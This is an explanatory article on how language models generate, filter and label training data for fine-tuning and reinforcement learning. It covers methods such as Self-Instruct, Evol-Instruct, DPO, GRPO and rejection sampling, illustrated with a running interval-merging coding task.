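# Using language models to generate, filter and label training data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

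## What a post-training data pipeline produces

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a given text. In pre-training, developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the resulting model can continue almost any passage. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, that continuing a web page is a different task from answering a request. Post-training is the set of later stages that train the model to answer requests, using smaller and more carefully designed datasets. Language models now produce a large part of that data. The part they produce is usually called synthetic data, which Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, defines broadly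 as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part.

The pipeline produces three things: example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pairs of answers for preference training, and tasks with a way to score answers for reinforcement learning (RL). One small programming task can illustrate all three. Suppose a person writes "write a function that merges overlapping intervals" as a seed task, from which a model will later make other tasks. An interval is a pair of numbers, a start and an end. Given [1, 3], [2, 6] and [8, 10], the function should return [1, 6] and [8, 10].

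### An answer to imitate

An SFT example consists of a prompt (the task text) and one answer. With the seed task as the prompt, the answer could be this Python function:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
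    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by start and goes through them in order. If an interval begins before the last merged interval ends, the function extends that merged interval; otherwise it adds a new one to the list.

SFT trains the model to reproduce this answer token by token, by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

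Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The model's parameters, which training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

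The SFT loss has the same formula whoever wrote the answer. Training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher, is called distillation. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the SFT loss from distillation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over every possible answer, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so the loss instead uses a single answer to which the teacher assigns high probability.

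Correctness appears nowhere in this loss. If the function had a bug, SFT would make the bug more probable along with everything else.

### A better and a worse answer

A preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Let the function above be the chosen answer. The rejected answer is identical except for one line:

```python
            merged[-1][1] = end
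```

Both versions return the same result on the sample input. On [1, 10] and [2, 3], the second version returns [1, 3] because it overwrites the end of the long interval with the end of the short one inside it.

To learn from such pairs one needs a link between the quality of two answers and the chance that a labeller picks the first. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

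The left side is the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$. On the right, the reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when $r_1$ is one point higher than $r_2$, and 0.88 when it is two points higher. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

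InstructGPT's developers used this formula to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts $r$, and then used RL to push the language model towards high predicted rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. They start from the standard RL goal: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a penalty $\beta$ times the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the trained model and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution,

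$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible answers, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be turned around to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

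The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

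The chosen answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and the sum runs over the $N$ pairs in the dataset. The reference model is usually a copy of the model after SFT. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both values of $\Delta_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

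The two functions in the interval pair are identical up to the faulty line. The shared tokens contribute equally to both values of $\Delta_\theta$ and cancel, so the training signal comes from the tokens that follow them.

### A task and a way to score it

An RL item contains no answer at all. It pairs a prompt with something that can score whatever answer the model produces. For the interval task this can be a checker, a program that runs a few unit tests:

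```python
assert merge([[1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10]]) == [[1, 6], [8, 10]]
assert merge([[1, 10], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 10]]
assert merge([]) == []
```

An answer that passes all the tests gets reward 1 and any other answer gets 0. During training the model generates a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the checker scores each, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

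Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with five answers, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.6, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.4 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. The mean estimates how well the model currently does on the prompt, and training weights each answer only by how far its reward is from that estimate.

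A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the difference between GRPO and a variant, Dr. GRPO, which omits it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the open model of that name, also omits it because it inflates the weight of prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.875 before the division and about −2.65 after it. With either formula, if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Useful RL prompts are therefore ones that the current model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

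Many prompts have no test to run. In one example from Lambert's textbook, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade answers, scores the response against a rubric, a list of criteria for this one prompt. Five of the ten criteria are hard rules, such as including exactly five distinct artifacts, and the other five are softer principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail. The judge's grade replaces the test result as the reward.

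### Who can do which job

People, programs and models can all contribute to these items, but few of them can do every job.

| Job | Person | Rule or reference answer | Unit test | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tasks | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Write answers | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Accept or reject an answer | yes | where the right answer has a fixed form | for code | with a cut-off score | yes, as judge |
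| Say which of two answers is better | yes | if only one passes | if only one passes | yes | yes, as judge |
| Score answers during RL | too slow | yes | yes | yes | yes, as judge |
| Settle what counts as correct | yes | no | no | no | can propose |

The last row matters even for a task as simple as merging intervals. The seed task does not specify whether [1, 3] and [3, 5] overlap. The function above merges them because it tests for "less than or equal". Someone has to decide which reading is intended, because a model that writes unit tests for the task will adopt one, and a checker built on those tests will reject every answer that follows the other.

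### From human to machine labour

In 2022 people still did most of this work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They wrote example answers for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for a comparison set of 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and one ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. RL used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. Even with this little data, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

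Researchers were already using models for some of this work. In Self-Instruct, a model wrote new tasks from a few human-written ones, and in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model labelled preferences according to written principles. Lambert nevertheless dates the main change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, because earlier models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to generate data or supervise its production. Models also became able to act as judges between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

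The SFT datasets then grew quickly. By Lambert's figures, Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Nearly all of the last increase came from longer examples, which went from an average of roughly 500 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000 as datasets for reasoning models began to include long chains of thought. Contractors probably could not write that much text.

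*A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a 2024 piece in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects on the methods of Meta, Nvidia and Apple, describes preferences as the only human data left in the standard recipe. This is slightly overstated, since Apple replaced human demonstrations only in some domains, according to the same piece. It also estimates that Meta spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more on preference data, but this is based on figures for Llama 2 and on rumour, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

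The shift from people to models is still uneven in 2026. Lambert considers models largely the settled choice for writing SFT answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The picture for preference data is more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers need this data as a proxy because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. Academic experiments find that model labels work about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. These can both be true, because the early academic results came mostly from chat tasks, and later work with broader evaluations got its best results by sending the difficult items to people and the rest to a model. However, the claim about the companies is one well-placed observer's reading, and nobody has measured it openly,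 since the companies publish little about what they buy. Ground truth has changed least, because people are still needed to create benchmarks and the reference labels behind them.

### What a label costs and how it goes wrong

Lower cost is much of the reason to use models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about 1 dollar and can cost more than 10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than 1 cent. Interconnects gives 100,000 preferences as the old rule of thumb for a full dataset. At those prices, human labels for the dataset would cost from about 100,000 dollars to over a million, and model labels would cost less than 1,000 dollars.

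Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have less noise but more bias. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, a rate that Ouyang and colleagues called quite high. Under the simplifying assumptions that every pair has one right label and that labellers err independently, this rate implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time and that a majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of independent errors, but voting can't remove the real disagreements that come from differences in taste.

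Bias does not shrink in this way. Lambert cites research in which language models rated their own answers above those of other models. If a judge has that tendency, three verdicts from it will mostly share the same error, and a model trained on 100,000 of its labels will acquire the tendency too. The rule is rough, and Lambert presents it as something people said in early debates about AI feedback. Model judges are also noisy, and other studies Lambert cites found them inconsistent from one evaluation to the next.

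## Expanding a few seed tasks into many prompts

A training set needs thousands of prompts, and people write them slowly. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could write most of them from a small set of human-written tasks. Most later methods keep the same basic loop and replace one part of it.

### The Self-Instruct loop

The pool starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one worked example. The teacher is the original GPT-3, which was not trained to follow instructions, so it has to infer the task from examples in its prompt.

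```
pool = 175 human-written tasks
repeat:
    draw 6 human-written and 2 model-written instructions from the pool
    the model continues the list with new instructions
    for each new instruction:
        drop it if its overlap with any pooled instruction is 0.7 or more
        drop it if it mentions images, graphs and the like
        the model writes an input and an output for it
        drop malformed or contradictory examples
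        add the task to the pool
```

Each draw includes two model-written instructions to make the new ones less similar to the seeds. For most tasks, the model writes the input first and then the output. For classification tasks, this order produced inputs skewed toward one label. For example, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences for a task about spotting grammar errors. The model therefore handles classification tasks by listing the possible labels first and then writing an input for each one.

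The overlap measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of words and LCS is the length of the shared sequence. For example, if the seed is "write a function that merges overlapping intervals", the instruction "write a function that counts overlapping intervals" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86. The filter drops it, although it is a different task. "Given pairs of start and end points, combine those that share any ground" describes the same task as the seed, but it shares only one word, scores 0.10 and passes the filter. The filter takes little compute and mostly catches copied phrasing.

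The run produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, about 300 instructions per seed. One of the researchers then checked 200 of the instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54% of cases.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (ROUGE-L against reference answers, out of 100), close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. Much of this gain came from learning to answer at all, which a model can learn even from data that is nearly half wrong. The original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. When Wang and colleagues added the generated tasks to a large human-made training set, the score rose only from 49.5 to 51.6.

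### Rewriting a task

Self-Instruct has no way to control the difficulty of its tasks. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced one, Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites existing tasks. Five of its six rewriting prompts make a task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or complicating the input with data such as a table or XML. The sixth produces a new and rarer task in the same domain. The prompt for adding a constraint limits each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty grows gradually over several rounds.

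The developers started from the 52,000 prompts of Stanford's Alpaca, which themselves came from 175 human seeds, and applied a randomly chosen rewriting prompt to each task in each of four rounds. This gave about 250,000 tasks. Four rules removed failed rewrites:

- ChatGPT judges that the new version adds nothing to the old one.
- The answer to it contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and stop words (words like "the" and "of").
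- The rewrite copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

Rewriting 52,000 tasks in each of four rounds gives 208,000 attempts, so by these rounded figures the rules removed only about 5% of the rewrites. None of the rules checks whether the new task makes sense, though the rewriting prompt does tell the model to keep it reasonable.

Three rewrites of the interval task show why this matters.

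| Variant | Prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | Write a function that merges overlapping intervals. Count touching ends as overlapping. For each merged interval, also return the largest number of original intervals that share a point. | Keep |
| New setting | A clinic lists its room bookings as pairs of times, such as 09:00 to 10:30. List the periods when at least one room is in use, joining bookings that follow without a gap. | Keep |
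| Ill-posed | Write a function that merges overlapping intervals. Where two of them conflict, keep the more important one. | Drop |

The harder version has a definite answer. For [1, 10], [2, 3] and [4, 5], the function should return [1, 10] with the number 2, while a careless solution that counts the merged intervals would return 3. The ill-posed version has no definite answer because each interval is only a start and an end, and nothing in the input ranks one above another. It still looks like an ordinary added constraint and would probably pass all four rules. The teacher would then choose an interpretation, perhaps that the longer interval takes priority, and write a fluent function for it, and the student would learn to guess in the same way.

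In *WizardLM*'s human evaluation, ten annotators compared answers to 218 test instructions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 70,000 of the evolved tasks had a win rate 12.4 points higher than Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Annotators preferred the answers of ChatGPT, its teacher model, in 40.8% of comparisons and its own in 28.0%, but on the hardest instructions they preferred its answers by 42.9% to 35.0%. The hard instructions are only part of a small test, so this lead could easily be noise. The lead over Vicuna is more reliable, though it shrank to 3.8 points on Vicuna's own test set.

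A later version, in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), drops the fixed list of rewriting methods. The model lists ways to make the given instruction more complex, makes a plan from the list, and follows the plan to rewrite the instruction.

Persona prompts are a more systematic source of new settings. The developer puts a short description of a person before the request, and the teacher writes a task that person might bring. A hospital scheduler could lead to the clinic bookings in the table, and a radio astronomer to overlapping observation windows. Variety then depends more on the list of personas and less on the teacher's sampling. However, a persona tends to change a task's topic more than the skill it requires. The clinic task is still solved by sorting by start time and extending the last period.

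### Working backwards from text

In all these methods a model writes both the task and the answer. Instruction backtranslation instead starts from a human-written text and has a model write the instruction that the text would answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers in reverse, so that it predicts the instruction from the answer. This model wrote instructions for 502,000 passages from web pages. A second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, rated every new pair on a five-point scale.

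Only 41,821 pairs, about 8%, passed the strictest cut-off. Training on the unfiltered pairs did not improve the student however many Li and colleagues added, while adding more of the highly rated pairs improved it steadily. They repeated the rating once with the improved model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, compared with 71.8% for Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human examples from the same source as the seeds.

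In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) combine real questions with real documents at a much larger scale. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, forums, search engines and existing datasets. After removing harmful queries and those that overlap with benchmarks, they turned about 18 million into templates by replacing each specific detail with a labeled blank. For example, "How do I merge two calendars in Outlook?" might become "How do I merge two [kind of file] in [program]?"

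A retrieval model matches each document with templates that the document's content could fill and answer. Another small model fills in the blanks and selects the answer from the document. At least 80% of every answer must be copied directly from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the first and last words of a long excerpt, and a program copies the text between them. A judge model then scores each prompt-answer pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score 4 or 5. The published dataset has more than a billion pairs.

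Patel and colleagues use the pairs to pre-train models from scratch. They report that these models give better free-form answers than models trained on the same number of tokens with standard pre-training or other ways of rewriting documents. This is only indirect evidence about post-training, where the model has already been trained on the documents once.

Both methods lower the risk of a wrong answer because a person wrote most of the answer text. The question may not fit that text, though, which is why the filtering is heavy.

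Magpie (2024) generates prompts without seed tasks or documents. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. The developer supplies only the marker that opens a user turn, and the model continues the text by writing a plausible user request. The developer then closes the turn and lets the model answer.

In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) tried the nearest equivalent on GPT-3.5, which was to send it an empty message. They got random answers instead of random questions, probably because a commercial service adds the markers itself, so the developer can't leave the user's turn open. Two million requests produced only 304,000 different texts.

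### Why a generator repeats itself

Chen and colleagues also gave a simpler demonstration of the same problem. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro 1,000 times for a random colour, and it gave only 33 different ones, nearly always choosing from the same few. When the prompt told the model to list 100 colours and then print the one at a randomly chosen position, the count rose to 383. Adding a second list, of variants of the chosen colour, raised it to 782.

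A model also can't see what it wrote in earlier, separate requests, so it can repeat itself. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, requested 200 batches of five exam questions and cleared the conversation after each batch. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was around 4%.

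Preference training appears to add to the repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews research on the causes, including a study that traced the loss of variety to the preference stage. In that study SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, all had essentially the same meaning. Most teachers are chat models that have been through this stage. (Training each generation of models on the last one's output can narrow the data further.)

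Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, mostly changes how the prompts are worded. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that a higher temperature increased surface variety without reliably making the examples more useful for training.

Lingo and Chhajer's system instead stores each accepted item as an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and rejects any new item whose cosine similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85. Unlike ROUGE-L, this check has a good chance of catching the reworded interval task. The system also discards ideas that the model itself rates as obvious, and before each batch it rewrites the prompt to list recent items, crowded areas and neglected categories.

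Near-duplicates reportedly fell to 0%, which is unsurprising because the filter removes items above 0.85 similarity and the duplicate count uses the same threshold. Better evidence comes from a check with a different embedding model, which supported the result, and from the number of distinct clusters of ideas, which was 17 or 18 in every run, compared with 2 to 17 for plain prompting. The cost was about 50 cents per 1,000 candidate items.

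### Measuring diversity and difficulty

A common measure of a dataset's diversity is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour:

$$D(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \min_{x' \neq x} d(x, x')$$

where $X$ is the dataset and $d$ is a distance between embeddings, such as one minus the cosine similarity. An exact duplicate contributes zero. Other measures count distinct words, add up all the pairwise distances, or sort the items into clusters and compute how evenly the dataset covers them.

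These measures can rank the same datasets quite differently. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 11 diversity measures on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, all drawn from one large pool. They fine-tuned a LLaMA-3-8B model on each dataset and checked which measures tracked its performance. Vocabulary measures did poorly because the words in good and bad datasets were about equally varied. The sum of all distances was insensitive to duplicates because the many distant pairs dominate it. Nearest-neighbour distance had the opposite fault of giving almost no credit to an item with a close neighbour.

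Their own measure, NovelSum, is a compromise between the last two:

$$\text{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

The rank is 1 for the item nearest to $x_i$, 2 for the next and so on, so near neighbours count most but distant items still count a little. The factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is larger where the source pool is dense, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two adjustments. Density matters most in fields like mathematics and code, where a model can learn different things from two texts that are close together, such as one on merging intervals and one on counting them.

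NovelSum correlated with performance at 0.97, but some of the 53 datasets consisted largely of deliberate duplicates, which widens the range of diversity and makes a high correlation easier to reach. GPT-4 also did the grading on both benchmarks. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), the best diversity measure on instructions was Self-BLEU, which scores how much the items in a set share short word sequences. It correlated with performance at only 0.42, while answer length alone reached 0.73. A high diversity score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset will produce a better student, at least until more groups have tested NovelSum on data they did not build for the purpose.

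A developer can have a model rate each task's difficulty, but the solve rate, the share of the student's attempts that succeed, measures it more directly. The solve rate depends on both the task and the student, so it changes as the student learns. It also determines how often an RL prompt gives no signal because every attempt in a group gets the same reward. With a solve rate of $p$ and eight independent attempts, the probability of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ and 43% at $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$.

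### Generating what the student still fails

Without guidance, a generator mostly writes the kinds of tasks that models already handle well. Several systems from 2024 used the student model's mistakes to guide generation. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) describes two of them: LLM2LLM, which writes new examples similar to those the student got wrong, and DataEnvGym, in which a teacher agent chooses what to generate based on the student's errors or weak skills. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, WebRL, which turns failed web-browsing interactions into new tasks.

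Work from 2026 puts more effort into finding what failures have in common. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* labels each training example with the fine-grained skills it requires. It uses DINA, a statistical model from educational testing, to help identify weak skills from the pattern of failures, and the generator then writes tasks for those skills.

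Such a list has to contain the right skill. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping et al., 2026) introduces EvoSyn, a system that can extend its own list. EvoSyn trains agents that use tools to handle customer requests such as flight changes. One model divides the generation budget among combinations of factors, such as the user's intent and the applicable policy. Other models plan and write the tasks, a teacher solves them, and a verifier keeps only valid solutions. After each round of SFT, another model examines the student's failures on a held-out set and either moves the budget towards weak areas or adds a new factor.

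On CAR-Bench, one of the test environments, the first round's failures clustered in tasks with many state-changing actions. The system added the number of these actions as a factor and generated more tasks with many of them. The remaining failures then involved looking up a lot of information, and the next round targeted those. A control version that could not see the failures proposed six new factors, but neither of these two.

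The student, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 39.4% of tasks before training and 77.8% afterwards, averaged over four test domains. The best competing synthesis method reached 64.5%. Removing the feedback lowered success from 72.6% to 61.3% on CAR-Bench and from 71.3% to 66.0% on airline tasks, so the feedback explains part of the gain. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Qwen3-30B as the generating model lowered the average to 61.2%, so the choice of generator mattered at least as much. The failures came from the same environments as the final test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other environments.

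A student model trained on its weak points can get worse at other things. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, describes two safeguards. The developers keep every source in the validation set, and any synthetic variants of it, out of the training mix. They also check each new batch for declines in performance outside the targeted errors.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to RL with a 4-billion-parameter coding agent. The generator started from a real code repository and wrote a problem statement, a reference solution and hidden tests. The new tests had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution, and the repository's existing tests had to stay stable. The agent then attempted the task several times. In the first four rounds the target was a solve rate of 50%, and the generator revised or discarded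 tasks that missed it. After about 300 tasks had been accepted, the agent trained on them, and the improved agent's attempts were used to calibrate the next batch.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, the task is to fix a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. They kept the code, the reference solution and the tests the same and changed only the problem statement. One version didn't say whether the endpoints belong to the interval or how to measure its width, and the student never solved it. A version that defined both had a solve rate of 50%. A third named the faulty class and gave an input that triggers the error, and the student solved it every time. A solve rate of zero can therefore mean that a task is ill-posed, as with the "more important" interval, rather than hard. The generator could repair the wording here because the tests already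 determined which interpretation was correct.

Over five rounds and about 1,500 tasks, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. Training on about 300 real tasks, selected for the same student by the same criterion, gave 48.0%, so the first synthetic batch was about as good as real data. The developers also used the benchmark as the validation set for choosing checkpoints, which probably inflates the later figures. After a first attempt at round five brought weaker gains, they switched to a stronger generator and lowered the target solve rate at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. Giving the untrained model a simpler set of tools had raised its score from 8.3% to 37.2%, a larger gain than all five rounds of training combined.

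The student was never given another model's solutions, but stronger models could still write its tasks and tests. Even in the last round, only 37.6% of the requirements in the problem statements matched any test.

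## Generating candidate answers and keeping the good ones

When a prompt comes with a way to check answers, a model can produce training answers through rejection sampling. It generates several candidates for each prompt, and the pipeline keeps only those that pass the check or score highest. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning.

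```
generator = starting model
repeat:
    for each prompt:
        the generator writes n candidates
        the check accepts or rejects each one
        keep some of the accepted candidates
    fine-tune the starting model on the kept answers
    generator = the fine-tuned model
```

The final training step is ordinary SFT. If the generator solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer among $n$ candidates is

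$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the student writes a correct function for merging intervals in one attempt out of four, so $p = 0.25$. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is correct is 68%. With 16, it is about 99%, and on average four are correct. The accuracy of the kept set depends on the tests.

### Why easy prompts fill the dataset

The formula gives very different results for easy and hard prompts.

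| Solve rate per attempt | Chance of a correct answer in 16 attempts | Average number correct in 16 | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 14.4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 4 | about 16 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 0.8 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.16 | 459 |

If the pipeline keeps every correct answer, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 90 times as many examples as one it solves 1% of the time, so the model trains mostly on prompts it can already solve.

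Capping the number of answers per prompt reduces the imbalance. With a cap of one, the ratio in this example drops from 90 to about 7. Selecting answers by reward-model score can also cause imbalance. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four candidates each, taking the best answer to each prompt gives every prompt one example, while taking the five highest scores overall gives the third prompt two and the fifth none. There is also little basis for comparing scores across prompts if the reward model was trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, which fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt.

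A cap can't help with a prompt when none of the sampled answers is correct. Sampling more answers can help, but the compute adds up quickly, so some pipelines first estimate the solve rate from a few samples. SPEED-RL does this, then uses most of its sampling compute on prompts of moderate difficulty. It was designed for RL, but a rejection-sampling pipeline could use the same estimate to decide which prompts get more attempts.

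### Training on the student's own answers

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied this loop to reasoning in 2022. A model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to it. This produced examples for hard questions too, but a model that has been given the answer may write a justification that would not have helped anyone find that answer.

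ReST-EM, from Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, left out the hints. It sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones up to a limit per problem, fine-tuned the base model on them, and repeated the process. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step is sampling and filtering, and the second is fine-tuning.

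It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the pipeline keeps answer $y$ and 0 if it discards it, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a sampled answer to prompt $x$ is kept. The average direction in which the first SFT step moves the model's parameters, per candidate, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)$$

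The right side is the direction that raises the chance of passing the check fastest. Rejection sampling is therefore a simple form of RL that learns only from successes. If the pipeline keeps every answer, $p_\theta(x)$ is always 1, its gradient is zero, and on average the model learns nothing. All the improvement comes from the filter, or from hints and special prompts that change what the model writes.

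This also suggests a limit, because the filter can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used STaR to train a small model, Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on six harder maths benchmarks. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 11.08% to 13.02%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) barely changed, from 46.30% to 46.32%. The model therefore became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without solving many new ones.

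RRV and colleagues then tried to make the model's answers more varied by prompting it to use each of a set of problem-solving strategies from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. They sampled 128 candidates for each combination of question and strategy, or 8,192 per question with all 64 strategies. From each set of 128, they discarded candidates with a wrong final answer and used a reward model to choose the one that best followed the strategy. Of the 7,473 questions, 7,112 remained after filtering.

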